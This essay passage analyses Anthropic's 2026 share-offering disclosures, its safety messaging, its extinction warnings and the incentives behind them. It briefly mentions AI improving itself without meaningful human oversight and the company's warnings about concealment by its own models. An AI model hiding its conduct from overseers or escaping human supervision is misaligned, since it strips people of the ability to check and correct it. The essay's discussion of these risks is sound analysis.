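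### Safety as a selling point and self-improvement as a need

Anthropic also presents safety as a reason to invest. On the cover of its *Form S-1*, it says that its legal structure is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. In the form's introduction, it says that AI could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well". If the benefits depend on good management, a company that specializes in careful development looks like a sound investment.

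Anthropic told investors less about what that care might cost them. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its "willingness to pay real costs for safety". He read the filing as saying that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did. Trading in its shares opened on 19 November, and before the end of the month investors learned that Anthropic was unilaterally delaying its next big training run, so the filing had understated the company's caution, at least in this case.

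The difference between audiences is clearest on recursive self-improvement. On 4 June, three days after the confidential submission, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published a post warning that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, and that the company's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. It also reports that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause.

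The public heard about recursive self-improvement as a reason to pause, but the prospectus presents it to investors as something the business needs to stay competitive. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Anthropic can reconcile the two by arguing that it has to use AI to build better AI if its rivals will, and that this is why it wants everyone to slow down together. This is the counterfactual argument applied to business, and it is consistent. But a reader who sees only one of the documents will get a very different idea of what the company hopes will happen depending on which one it is.

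Anthropic then added more warnings in its amended filing of 2 November, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) describes. The company said that AI-assisted research might make its models more capable faster than it could develop, test and apply safeguards, and that it might soon reach its policy's threshold. It did not intend to let Claude design frontier models by itself without effective human supervision, even if that became technically possible, and was considering changing its Responsible Scaling Policy to guarantee human control. The article notes that sceptics will see these warnings, too, as advertising.

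### Why lawyers would have included the warning anyway

Under American law, a company selling shares to the public risks far more by warning too little than by warning too much. It must describe the main risks of the investment. If it leaves out an important fact, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they can show that they checked carefully. Courts also tend to side with a company that gave a specific warning when shareholders later complain that its hopes didn't come true.

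Suppose the sentence about existential risk had deterred investors from contributing 0.01% of the roughly $81 billion that Anthropic raised, or about $8 million. If leaving it out created even a 0.5% chance of having to pay $5 billion in damages, the expected cost would be $25 million. All these numbers except the $81 billion are invented. On these figures, a board that thought extinction was nonsense would still have included the sentence, because it protects the company after a disaster short of extinction, or if shareholders complain that the company hid what its staff believed.

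The State of AI pointed out in September that Anthropic was about to describe its risks in a document signed by its officers and directors, only weeks after Hubinger had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Any lawyer suing Anthropic later would have quoted him, so by October the company could hardly have left those beliefs out. The words "within our organization" look like a response to that problem, though the lawyers may have chosen them before Hubinger wrote anything.

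The prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe its statements about extinction, and no evidence that they don't, because a sincere board and a cynical one would have approved nearly the same text.

Securities law also discourages companies from promoting their shares before a listing. In 2004 Google had to add a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the magazine had published it while such publicity was restricted. Amodei's interviews in June and September 2026 came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. If its lawyers had thought that talk of catastrophe would obviously excite investors, they would have had good reason to stop him. They presumably regarded it as public policy discussion, though they may have decided that nobody could stop him.

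### Whether alarm pays

Anthropic's safety reputation helps it hire, but a company that recruits people by telling them the stakes are enormous will also employ people who act on that belief. Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter discussing Coxon's resignation on PBS, said Coxon had moved from OpenAI a few months earlier because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon then resigned and said publicly that Anthropic was gambling with everyone's lives.

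The effect of the warnings on customers is harder to see. The State of AI argues that existential risk was an "unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss for five years, because it set the company apart from its competitors. Anthropic's sales grew while its leaders were issuing warnings. 虎嗅网 reports revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with more than 11,900 customers spending over $100,000 each. But those customers were buying a product that writes software well, and they might have bought as much if Anthropic had never mentioned extinction.

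The warnings were loudest in September 2026, so the third quarter's results are a rough test of whether they affected business. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $17.0 billion for the quarter, up about 47% on the second. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, with $5 billion spent on short-term computing power. Revenue growth slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes to disappointing models and strong competition from OpenAI, without mentioning the warnings. Only three weeks of the quarter followed Coxon's resignation, and large customers take longer than that to change suppliers, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the warnings alarmed them.

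Anthropic's warnings about AI didn't deter investors. Fortune described the company in June as worth almost $1 trillion, and its value had grown to about $1.5 trillion by its record share sale in November, a month after it told buyers that AI might pose existential risks. Revenue was also growing quickly over those months, so the increase doesn't show that the warnings raised the price.

An extinction warning shouldn't affect the share price much even if investors believe it. Suppose (again with invented figures) that $100 of Anthropic shares will be worth $120 in a year if humanity survives, and $100 of bonds will be worth $105. A 10% chance of extinction cuts the expected values to $108 and $94.50. The shares are still better by the same proportion, because extinction would make both worthless. Shareholders have more reason to worry about a disaster that destroys the company but not the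 rest of the economy, such as an accident after which the government shuts it down.

The warnings can also be used against the companies in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as *Claims Journal* reported that month. The non-profits want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Anthropic might have been sued even without its warnings, since the non-profits also sued Meta, whose leaders have sounded much less alarmed.

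The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has more to do with safety claims than with warnings. CBS News reported in October that the commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that sells itself as careful gives regulators more promises to check against its conduct, though the incidents of 2026 would probably have interested them anyway.

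Some of the political hostility comes from the warnings, including David Sacks's attack and President Trump's dismissal of the September call for a slowdown. The subscribers' antitrust suit also arose from that call. But Anthropic's most expensive political fight, with the Pentagon, began over military use of its models, not over its warnings. Nolan recounts that in February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a risk to national security.

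In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends and lead some customers to delay or cancel purchases. Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that it will risk losing business to keep a limit on how people use its models. It is much weaker evidence that the company believes AI could cause human extinction, since someone who thinks that risk is zero could refuse to help with surveillance for ordinary moral reasons.

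The money AI companies may have gained by warning about AI's dangers far exceeds what the warnings have cost them so far, but hardly any of it can be traced to the warnings. The costs are easier to trace. This evidence isn't enough to say confidently whether the warnings help or hurt the companies financially.

### What experiments on warnings suggest

Psychologists have found that a warning can help sell a product. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (2013), Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed people advertisements for products including cigarettes, some with a warning about side effects. The warning put people off if they expected to get the product soon. If they had to wait, people who had seen the warning bought more than people who hadn't, apparently because they thought less about the danger over time and remembered the seller as honest.

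Something similar might happen with AI. A manager choosing a programming tool has little reason to think about extinction, but may well remember that one supplier seemed candid. An extinction warning should also deter buyers less than a health warning does, because a smoker can avoid the harm by not smoking, while a business faces the same danger whether it buys from Anthropic or OpenAI. This is speculation from an experiment on consumer goods, and no published experiment seems to test how warnings about catastrophe affect sales of AI. Researchers could easily run one by showing business buyers the same model and test results, including the maker's warning for half of them, and seeing which group was willing to pay more.

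By contrast, John Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that after regulators required American companies to include risk factors in their annual reports, riskier companies wrote more about their risks and investors took notice. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu reported in 2016 that markets reacted more strongly when the text was specific, with names, places and amounts. Anthropic's sentence on existential risk has none of these. Its warnings about the Pentagon and about concealment by its own models are much more specific, so investors probably pay more attention to them.

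### What incentives can show about sincerity

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the idea of such a plot is plainly false. He points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also says company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings before they had AI companies".

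The survey shows that people with no commercial interest can hold these beliefs, so voicing them doesn't prove a commercial motive. The survey can't show what a particular executive believes. The point about timing is good but overstated, because Sam Altman's warnings became milder within the year, once he had donors and recruits to win over for OpenAI.

This evidence doesn't fit well with the theory that companies exaggerate the danger to attract money. Anthropic's 2021 funding announcement didn't mention catastrophe, and its prospectus covered extinction in one careful sentence. Both were addressed to investors, and both were calmer than what Anthropic's staff were saying elsewhere or would soon say. Coxon, who had heard executives talk in private, thought they chose milder words for the press. If money is distorting the stated risk, these cases suggest that it lowers the estimate. A cynic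 can reply that investors also follow the news, so Anthropic could make its dramatic claims in interviews while keeping its official documents restrained.

Incentives affect how much weight a statement deserves as evidence, but they can't show whether Amodei was sincere on CNN, because a sincere man under pressure might give the same evasive answer as an insincere one. His wealth can't show this either, since he would profit from Anthropic's success whether he thought the risk was 1% or 25%.

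Anthropic could make its statements about risk easier to compare. Each year, it could run an anonymous survey of its directors and staff, asking for the probability that AI causes human extinction within ten years and, separately, the probability of a lesser catastrophe, always with the same definitions. It could publish the spread of answers in its annual report, where misleading investors has legal consequences, and Amodei could give the same figures to Congress and on television. The staff might still be wrong about the danger, and people with shares might bias their answers. But interviewers who ask Amodei whether AI could kill everyone could also ask whether he agrees with the published figures.
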